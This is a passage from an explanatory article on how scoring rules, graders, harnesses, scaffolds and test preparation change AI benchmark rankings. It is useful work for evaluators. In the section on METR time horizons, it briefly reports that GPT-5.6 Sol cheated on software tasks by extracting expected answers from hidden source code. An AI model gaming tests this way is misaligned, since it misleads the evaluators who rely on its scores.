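A model's results on AA-Omniscience depend on how much it knows and how readily it declines to answer, which can vary separately. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. These figures imply net scores of about 0 and −10, with GPT-5 lower because it guessed more.

None of the three metrics isolates either property. Accuracy comes closest to measuring knowledge, but a cautious model loses the points it would have gained by guessing. Carbon gave no answer or only a partial one on about 37% of the questions. If it could have answered about a quarter of those correctly, its accuracy would have matched Fable 5.1's. So Fable 5.1's lead in accuracy does not show that it knows more than Carbon.

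The hallucination rate comes closest to measuring willingness to abstain, but it also depends on knowledge, because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose model X answers 80 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, while model Y answers 40 correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 50. X has a hallucination rate of 50% and Y has one of 17%, although they make the same number of errors and X gives twice as many correct answers. No penalty for errors would justify ranking Y first. The hallucination rate is useful for describing how a model behaves on questions it does not answer correctly, but it is a poor way to rank models.

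The net score combines both properties, with the cost of an error fixed at 1. Jackson and colleagues point out one consequence, which is that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of the 36 models at launch. They regard this as a rare problem, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. (A constant answer can also earn a respectable F1 score on some safety benchmarks, for a different reason.)

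Better measurement would give more precise shares of right and wrong answers, but it would not determine how heavily to penalize an error, because that depends on how the answers are used. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm in practice, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. Choosing the weights in a composite score raises the same difficulty.

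Many benchmarks set the penalty for wrong answers at zero, which is also a choice. Under this right-or-wrong grading, an answer with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. Benchmark makers could let users choose their own penalty by publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers.

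### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Scoring rules can also differ in how much reliability they require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, computes two scores from the same attempts at software tasks, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that relates the probability of success to that time. The two scores, called time horizons, are the task lengths at which the curve predicts the model would succeed 50% and 80% of the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

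The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)^β),

where *L* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a large β, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives (*L*/*h*)^β = 1/4, and therefore

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model can have a longer 50% horizon than another model but a shorter 80% horizon if its curve is so shallow that it fails fairly often even on short tasks. METR's original estimates for two models from late 2025 show this pattern. The slopes in the last column are calculated from the two horizons.

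| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 0.85 |

The two curves cross at about 46 minutes, where both models have about a 75% chance of success. According to the curves, Opus 4.5 is more likely to succeed on longer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on shorter ones. A user who can retry failed tasks might care about the 50% horizon, while one who cannot would want 80% or more. The user has to set the required success rate, as with the penalty for errors.

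However, the published figures don't establish this reversal. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon, which includes Opus 4.5's estimate of 289 minutes. The models' 80% horizons are only five minutes apart. A paired comparison might still distinguish the models.

METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions gives another reason for doubt. METR compared ways of fitting the curves by leaving out groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on them, and a version with one slope for all models predicted best. If all models share a slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two horizons must rank the models in the same order. The models' true slopes may still differ, but with only about 230 tasks, the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

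The slope is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell even though the altered results are strictly better, because the curve is steeper when it doesn't have to fit failures on easy tasks. This is a weakness of the fitted curve, and no preference about reliability would justify it. METR also found that a mistake in its earlier fits had made all the curves slightly too shallow. It corrected the mistake in March 2026, after publishing the estimates in the table.

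Evaluators also choose how to count attempts in which a model cheats, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on the same harness. An evaluator who counts successful cheating as success measures something different from one who counts it as failure, even if both score the same transcripts.

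### Rescoring coding agents

Rescoring can also help explain a disagreement between two benchmarks. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, coding agents try to make existing software run faster, and each task has a reference patch, the improvement the software's own developers made. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares eight agents that appear on both leaderboards and use the same agent software, OpenHands, with different models.

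GSO's score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference. A patch that achieves 90% of the reference speedup gets no credit. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit by dividing the agent's speedup by the reference speedup on each task, then taking the harmonic mean of these ratios (the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio). Ratios below 0.001 count as 0.001.

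The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings have a Spearman's rho of 0.452 and put 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. When Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, rho rose to 0.762 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 6. The difference in scoring rules therefore accounts for part of the disagreement. The rest could come from the tasks or from chance, since a single task separates second and third place on GSO.

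Scoring both benchmarks by SWE-fficiency's rule instead reduced their agreement. Rho fell to 0.238, and 11 of the 28 pairs were reversed. If the difference in rules were the only cause of disagreement, applying either rule to both benchmarks should have improved agreement, so the harmonic mean in SWE-fficiency's rule evidently adds some disagreement itself.

Suppose an agent matches the reference on 497 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks and gets the minimum ratio, 0.001, on the last. That task adds 1/0.001 = 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals, while the other 497 tasks together add only 497. The agent's score, a harmonic mean, is therefore 498/1,497, or 0.33. An agent that achieves half the reference speedup on every task scores 0.50 and ranks higher. Under GSO's rule, the first agent would score 99.8% and the second would score zero.

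The real results are nearly as lopsided. Chen and colleagues found that an agent's ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines its score. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task made up a third of the sum. The researchers then raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum.

| Model in the agent | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank, minimum 0.5 |
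|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With this change, the SWE-fficiency ranking is close to GSO's: the ranks in the table give a rho of 0.90, with 3 pairs reversed. Most of the disagreement between the two leaderboards therefore seems to come from how heavily SWE-fficiency counts a few very bad results. With only eight agents, though, the correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% interval for the official rho of 0.452 runs from about −0.37 to 0.88, so the pattern might not hold for other agents.

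Chen and colleagues consider severe penalties for slow patches reasonable, and they do not claim that 0.5 is the right minimum. A company that would be badly hurt by one very slow operation might prefer the official score. But a reader who sees only the ranks cannot tell whether an agent is weaker on most tasks or failed badly on a few.

In other cases, rescoring reveals a fault in one of the rules. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* reports that two metrics stopped agreeing as the number of genes under comparison grew. It also reports that increasing the number of genes to the maximum changed the winner in 86.7% of the comparisons under precision, but in at most 33.3% under the other three metrics.

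Part of the cause is a statistical error. Many of the models predict one average response, which the evaluation software copies to match the number of real cells. A significance test then treats the copies as independent observations. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this inflates the test statistic about 7.6 times, so tiny predicted effects pass as significant. This affects precision because the number of genes it compares depends on how many of a model's predictions pass the test. The evaluator should fix the test or avoid the affected settings, because the two rankings do not reflect different needs.

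### Changes that cannot alter the order

An evaluator can sometimes prove, before rescoring any answers, that a different scoring rule will not change the ranking. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) describe two such cases in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*.

If the evaluator renames the categories in the same way in the answer key and the models' answers, accuracy and the standard F1 scores stay the same, because the same answers still match the key. Scores can change only if the scoring rule refers to particular names, for example by giving one category extra weight.

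Second, model A stays ahead of model B if its lead is larger than the combined size of the changes in their scores. Suppose A leads by 6 points and neither score moves by more than 2. In the worst case, A loses 2 points and B gains 2, which leaves A ahead by 2.

An evaluator can calculate in advance how much a corrected answer key could change accuracy scores. If the corrected key differs from the old one on 2% of the questions, no model's accuracy can change by more than 2 points, so a model that leads another by more than 4 points will stay ahead. A smaller lead may also hold, but the evaluator has to rescore the answers to find out.

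Lu and colleagues tested how often the order of models changes in practice. The main task was finding relations between the people, places and organisations in a document. They kept the models' predictions fixed and varied the scoring function, the answer key and the threshold, which is how confident a model must be before a relation counts as predicted. They compared models on the gap between their performance on relations within one sentence and on relations that span several. The order changed in 13 of 57 checks on 21 pairs of models.

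Ten of the 13 changes came from replacing the models' own thresholds with a fixed one of 0.5. These ten are not independent, because they share the same comparison and many of the same models. The fixed threshold also works very badly for some models, lowering one family's F1 by 47 to 61 points, so few people would use it for those models. The other three came from the answer key, and none came from the scoring function.

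In the clearest case involving the answer key, one model's gap was 0.031 larger than another's under the original key but 0.005 smaller under a revised key that added missing relations. The shift of 0.036 is larger than chance would explain, but the 0.005 difference is not (95% interval −0.019 to 0.009). The revised key therefore removed the first model's larger gap, but the data do not establish that it reversed the order. Both models were retrained versions of published systems, so the result may not carry over to the originals.

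In other fields, Lu and colleagues found that changing the rule moved scores more than ranks. Stricter tests for computer code cut one pass rate from 79% to 66% but left three coding models in the same order. Among 16 machine translation systems, replacing the common metric BLEU with chrF, which also compares strings of text, reversed the order of 3 of 120 pairs. Replacing it with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, reversed 10. For 45 systems that extract relations from single sentences, a corrected answer key reversed 88 of 990 pairs, and in 40 of those the two systems were within half a point of each other.

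## Checking how much the test procedure contributes

After checking the scoring rule, an evaluator can look for method effects. These can come from the grader, the required answer format, the harness, or the model's practice with similar tests. The evaluator changes one of these, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the models' ranking changes.

### Swapping one part at a time

A crossed design combines every version of one part of the procedure with every version of another. Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points on benchmark 1 and trails it by 5 on benchmark 2. The benchmarks have different questions and graders, and either could cause the reversal. So the evaluator has both graders judge the answers to both sets of questions. This table gives A's lead in each combination, with the original benchmarks at the top left and bottom right.

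| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 | +4 | −4 |
| Questions 2 | +3 | −5 |

Changing the grader moves A's lead by 8 points with either set of questions, while changing the questions moves it by only 1 point with either grader. The reversal therefore comes from the grader. If the lead had changed sign between the rows instead, it would have come from the questions. That could mean the benchmarks measure different properties, or only that the wording of one set suits B.

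A change in test procedure can reverse the ranks of two models only if it affects one model more than the other, which is called an interaction. A strict grader who takes 10 points off every model changes all the scores but none of the ranks.

Having every grader score the same answers takes little extra work, because each model answers each question only once. Changing the format or harness requires new answers, so the evaluator also has to allow for variation between runs.

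### Five safety benchmarks and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) crossed the prompts and scorers of five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests. A scorer is an AI judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies, but their scorers use different criteria. HarmEval's scorer flags any response that raises an ethical concern, JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details, and ForbiddenQuestions' flags a response that provides some level of answer. HEx-PHI's rates how far a response violates policy, and StrongREJECT's combines refusal, specificity and convincingness.

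Pairing every prompt set with every scorer gives 25 conditions, five of which are the original benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models: four widely used instruction-tuned models, three "abliterated" versions (altered so that they rarely refuse), and six popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that response, so differences between scorers on a prompt set can't come from the models answering differently.

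The scorers differed greatly in severity. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer labelled 97.4% of the responses to its prompts unsafe. For the same responses, StrongREJECT's scorer labelled about 45% unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. A scorer that flags almost everything cannot separate the models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out when they compared rankings.

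Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompt set and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. However, scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models (*p* = 0.05), and they call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". These standard deviations also reflect the level of the scores, which a uniformly harsh scorer can change without affecting how the models rank.

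JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent rates across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to the strict threshold of JailbreakBench's scorer, although a scorer that flags few responses also leaves less room for the rate to vary. The scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts (0.197) and least on StrongREJECT's (0.107). HarmEval's prompts were selected for toxic wording, while StrongREJECT's were selected for having specific answers that a judge can check.

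The rankings were stable at the extremes but much less stable in the middle. Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed among the three safest models in every condition, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 ranks, and one finance model ranged over nine positions. The models in the middle may have such similar scores that small changes move them several places, and some of this movement could be chance. A buyer can still rely on these benchmarks to identify an abliterated model, but not to choose between two models of middling safety.

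Khan and Hadfield-Menell also applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison to ten categories of harm. The first column of figures below is the average Spearman's rho between different benchmarks' rankings for the same category, and the second is the average between rankings for that category and for other categories within the same benchmark. A category meets the criterion if the first figure is higher.

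| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
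| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass, but the margins are tiny. A single correlation of 0.842 from 13 models has a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, so the differences in the first seven rows could easily be due to chance. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only a little, because every pair uses the same 13 models. The gaps in the last three rows are more than ten times as large as most of the other gaps. For privacy, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the category, as in Campbell and Fiske's example of the schoolchildren's ratings.

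The scorers disagreed most on prompts such as one asking how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. This suggests that the scorers disagree because they define harm differently, so a reversal that comes from the scorer can still reflect a real difference in what the benchmarks measure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not vary the judge, the instructions and the threshold separately. Doing so would help to distinguish a different definition of harm from an unreliable judge. They also matched categories by name, so two benchmarks' privacy prompts may cover different behaviour. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

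### Finding the answer in the output

Software often has to extract a model's answer from its output before the answer can be graded, and this step may fail for some models but not others. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by running ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks.

Some of the faults made scores meaningless. RedSage-Bench stopped each model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it never reached an answer, and removing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. The SecEval benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages happened to match the answer key. With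 a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

A fault in the test procedure can also raise a score. One task in the CTI-Bench benchmark excluded unreadable answers from the total. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, but both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong would give 0.2%, but neither figure measures the model's knowledge. Under a standard procedure that Berriche and colleagues developed, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

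Differences in test procedure can make nearly identical tasks rank models differently. In both CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify the group behind an attack. Across the ten models, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall's tau-b of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. Ignoring ties, about 36% and 38% of model pairs were in opposite orders. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to scoring conventions, such as whether a model gets credit for giving an attacker's alternative name. With only ten models, though, these values are imprecise. Two unrelated rankings would produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.29 more than a fifth of the time.

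Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks again with their standard procedure for prompts, settings, answer extraction and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings was 0.42 to 0.73 on six benchmarks, but 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on a set of 100 security questions from MMLU. On the MMLU questions, all four models that specialise in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. Their original ranks could have reflected compatibility with the test software, which would mislead a company that chose a model by rank.

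The large moves do not come from the selection of questions. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But the new procedure also generated new answers, and resampling the questions does not measure how much results vary between runs. The new ranking is also not necessarily the true one, because the procedure relies on a single AI judge and on choices that others could reasonably make differently.

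Whether a formatting failure should count against a model depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Berriche and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format because they found that none of the eight benchmarks was designed to measure format compliance. A company whose software can read only one format might prefer the original scores if the test requires that format.

### Multiple choice or free text

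A question's format can also change the score, even when its content stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same items with and without answer options. Removing the options raised scores by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It lowered scores by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

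However, the grading changed along with the format. Software extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge assessed the free text. The gaps therefore reflect the combined effect of format and grading. To separate the two, an evaluator would need to have one judge assess both formats. The choice of grader can matter a great deal, since in the same project, replacing the AI judge with a search for words typical of refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

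A scaffold, which is a program that organises a model's work into several steps or calls, can change a test's format without the evaluator noticing. In the project's main study, Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One of these, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and combines the results. It dropped the answer options from most of the parts, so the model was often answering an open question on a nominally multiple-choice test. Average safety scores fell by 7.3 points with map-reduce, but by only 0.8 with each of the other two scaffolds.

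The average effect of map-reduce does not show how much the effect varies between models, and that variation matters for rankings. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The gap between them therefore changed by 35.6 points, almost as much as the range of the six models' scores without a scaffold (11% to 49%).

Format also complicates comparisons between benchmarks, since two multiple-choice tests may agree partly because both are multiple choice.

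### What the harness keeps between steps

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can contribute to a score. In this reasoning benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

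The two headline scores also come from runs with different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. ARC Prize's full results separate the effect of this setting from the effect of the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
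| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter adds about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter. A single number for the effect of either the harness or reasoning effort would therefore be misleading.

The dispute over which harness is fair began with an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's scores rose when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed old context. According to the news site The Decoder, the model had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's Opus 5 with OpenAI's own settings, and argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical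 setup. ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. But identical conditions can still favour one provider if its models depend less on the features the harness leaves out.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use those features.

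The choice of harness affects the order of the latest models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the same harness, at 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

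Fable 5.2 therefore leads by about 9 points when both models use the Standard harness. Comparing its 79% with Astra's 100% would put Astra 21 points ahead, but that comparison changes both the model and the harness. A crossed design would also require Fable 5.2's score with the features Anthropic designed for it. Astra's 100% is the maximum, so Fable 5.2 could at best tie with it in that setup and would lose its lead. Fable 5.2's missing score is needed to tell whether Astra would be ahead.

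### Unequal preparation

Models also differ in how much their training resembled the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such preparation "training on the test task". A model need not have seen the actual questions, since practice with similar ones can be enough. The researchers argue that this training may explain why one family of models seems superior to another, and propose giving every model the same relevant training before testing it.

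Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, studied 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, then tested the copy on other questions. They compared the resulting rankings with those of the original models.

The average Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%, so equal preparation removed about half of the reversals. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had agreed least with the others, and its average tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

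Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new rankings agree only because of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might make the models alike, or it might make every benchmark measure how well a model responds to fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, they measured each model's perplexity, which shows how well it predicts ordinary text, using texts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, which have not learned to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore did not create this order, at least among base models.

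For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is a poor guide. That is plausible, but the objection still has no good answer for the kind of model most people use.

Another result partly supports the objection. Before the extra training, the language-understanding benchmarks agreed more with each other (0.54) than with benchmarks of other skills (0.33 to 0.52). Afterwards, they agreed with each other at 0.75 and with the rest at 0.71 to 0.76, so the discriminant evidence for this category had almost disappeared. The rankings cannot show whether the earlier distinction came mostly from differences in preparation or whether the training removed real differences between the models' skills.

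The training data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs no separate training set. It first trains the model on one example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. In the second stage, the model is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often over repeated attempts.

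With this method, the correlation between the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The choice of the single example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. Because practising on the test questions could give models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The results were almost the same for both halves.

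Their results also show that giving models the same extra training does not erase every difference between them. Versions of one mathematics model fine-tuned for reasoning originally beat the base model by an average of 27 points, and this lead nearly vanished after they all received the same extra training. But one version, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept its advantage.

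Whether to use this method depends on the decision. A company that plans to fine-tune a model wants to know how good the model can become, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Someone who will use the model as it is should test it that way, because they will not benefit from ability that appears only after more training. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, so the method is hard to apply to many of the models that buyers compare.

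Equal preparation could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend effort on training for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, training every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality.

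### Splitting the variation into its sources

Generalizability theory puts these checks into one calculation. It treats the benchmarks and scaffolds in a study as samples of those the evaluator might have used, and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. In a study that runs every model on every benchmark with every scaffold, each score is the sum of

overall average + model + benchmark + scaffold + model × benchmark + model × scaffold + benchmark × scaffold + remainder.

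The multiplication signs stand for interactions. A large model × benchmark term means that different models do well on different benchmarks. The remainder contains the three-way interaction and chance variation.

The terms for benchmark, scaffold and benchmark × scaffold raise or lower all models equally, so they cannot change the ranking. Let *V* be the variance of the model term, *B* that of model × benchmark, *S* that of model × scaffold, and *R* that of the remainder. If the evaluator averages each model's scores over *b* benchmarks and *s* scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient is

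*G* = *V* / (*V* + *B*/*b* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*b* × *s*)).

This is the reliability of the average score when a repeat of the measurement would use different benchmarks and scaffolds.

Suppose that *V* = 20, *B* = 30, *S* = 4 and *R* = 24.

| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.78 |

With four benchmarks and four scaffolds, doubling the benchmarks helps much more than doubling the scaffolds, because the interaction with benchmarks is larger. An evaluator with a limited budget can use this calculation to decide whether to add benchmarks or scaffolds.

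In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation but do not affect the order of the models. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) or its type of training and deployment (2%). Interactions between the benchmark and these characteristics accounted for about 15%, and the remainder was another 15%.

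If the whole remainder counts as error, these shares imply a coefficient of roughly 0.85 for the average of the six benchmarks. The estimate applies to groups of models with the same contributor, architecture and type. Hardy and colleagues warn against relying on individual higher-order interactions, because many combinations are rare. The coefficient would be lower among the leading models alone, because their scores span a narrower range.

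Gringras's main study contains 60,112 scored answers, but they come from only six models on four benchmarks. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the type of scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold figure describes an average effect and leaves out opposite changes like those of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, so it does not show that scaffolds are harmless.

The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The average safety score would be useless for ranking models on other benchmarks of the same kinds if the true coefficient were at the bottom of this range, and fairly reliable if it were at the top. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence of near-zero generalizability across benchmarks, but the interval in its October 2026 version supports neither that reading nor the claim that the benchmarks agree. Gringras concludes that such an uncertain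 composite score should not decide whether a company releases a model.

The interval is wide because the study has so few models and benchmarks. If scores are normally distributed, the true variance between models could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the variance estimated from six models. The estimate of variance between benchmarks is even less precise because it is based on only four.

Even a precise coefficient of 0.25 would not show that the benchmarks were faulty, because they measure different properties (social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy) and a model could be good at one and bad at another. Each benchmark also has its own questions and grading, so the model × benchmark term mixes differences between properties with differences between methods. Separating the two would require a design like Campbell and Fiske's, with several methods for each property.

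## Testing whether two benchmarks measure the same property

Campbell and Fiske's full test can help show whether a reversal reflects two different properties. The evaluator measures several constructs with each of several methods, puts the correlations among all the scores in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, and then compares particular cells.

### Reading the matrix

Suppose an evaluator measures reasoning and honesty, each with a multiple-choice test and a free-text test that an AI judge grades. Every model takes all four tests. This table gives hypothetical correlations between the models' scores, with each test's reliability in brackets.

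| | Reasoning, choice | Honesty, choice | Reasoning, free text | Honesty, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty, choice | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, free text | 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.88) | |
| Honesty, free text | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The evaluator checks four things:

1. Tests of the same construct by different methods should clearly agree. Here the two reasoning tests correlate 0.65 and the two honesty tests 0.55, which is the convergent evidence.
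2. These values should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method, which are 0.20 and 0.25.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different constructs under the same method, which are 0.45 for multiple choice and 0.40 for free text.
4. The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern under every method. This check needs at least three constructs. If honesty tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks politeness in multiple choice, it should do so in free text too.

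Both constructs pass the checks that apply to them. The table also shows a method effect, since the correlation between reasoning and honesty is about 0.2 higher when the tests share a format.

Now suppose the two honesty tests correlated only 0.30 and the two multiple-choice tests 0.70. Honesty would narrowly pass the second check but fail the third, because a model's multiple-choice honesty score would predict its multiple-choice reasoning score better than it predicted its free-text honesty score. If two models ranked in opposite orders on the two honesty tests, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the difference in format caused the reversal.

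Noise can make a sound test fail these checks. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between the honesty tests from 0.55 to 0.67. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends first estimating the correlations between the underlying traits, then testing whether each required difference is larger than chance would explain. Its example uses data on 18,047 people, but a panel of a few dozen models is too small to fit such a detailed statistical model.

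A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske give the classic example of a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated 0.28 with each other on average. They correlated 0.33 with parts of a mental alertness test that used different methods, so the data gave no support for social intelligence as a separate ability.

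### Fifty-six benchmarks under eleven labels

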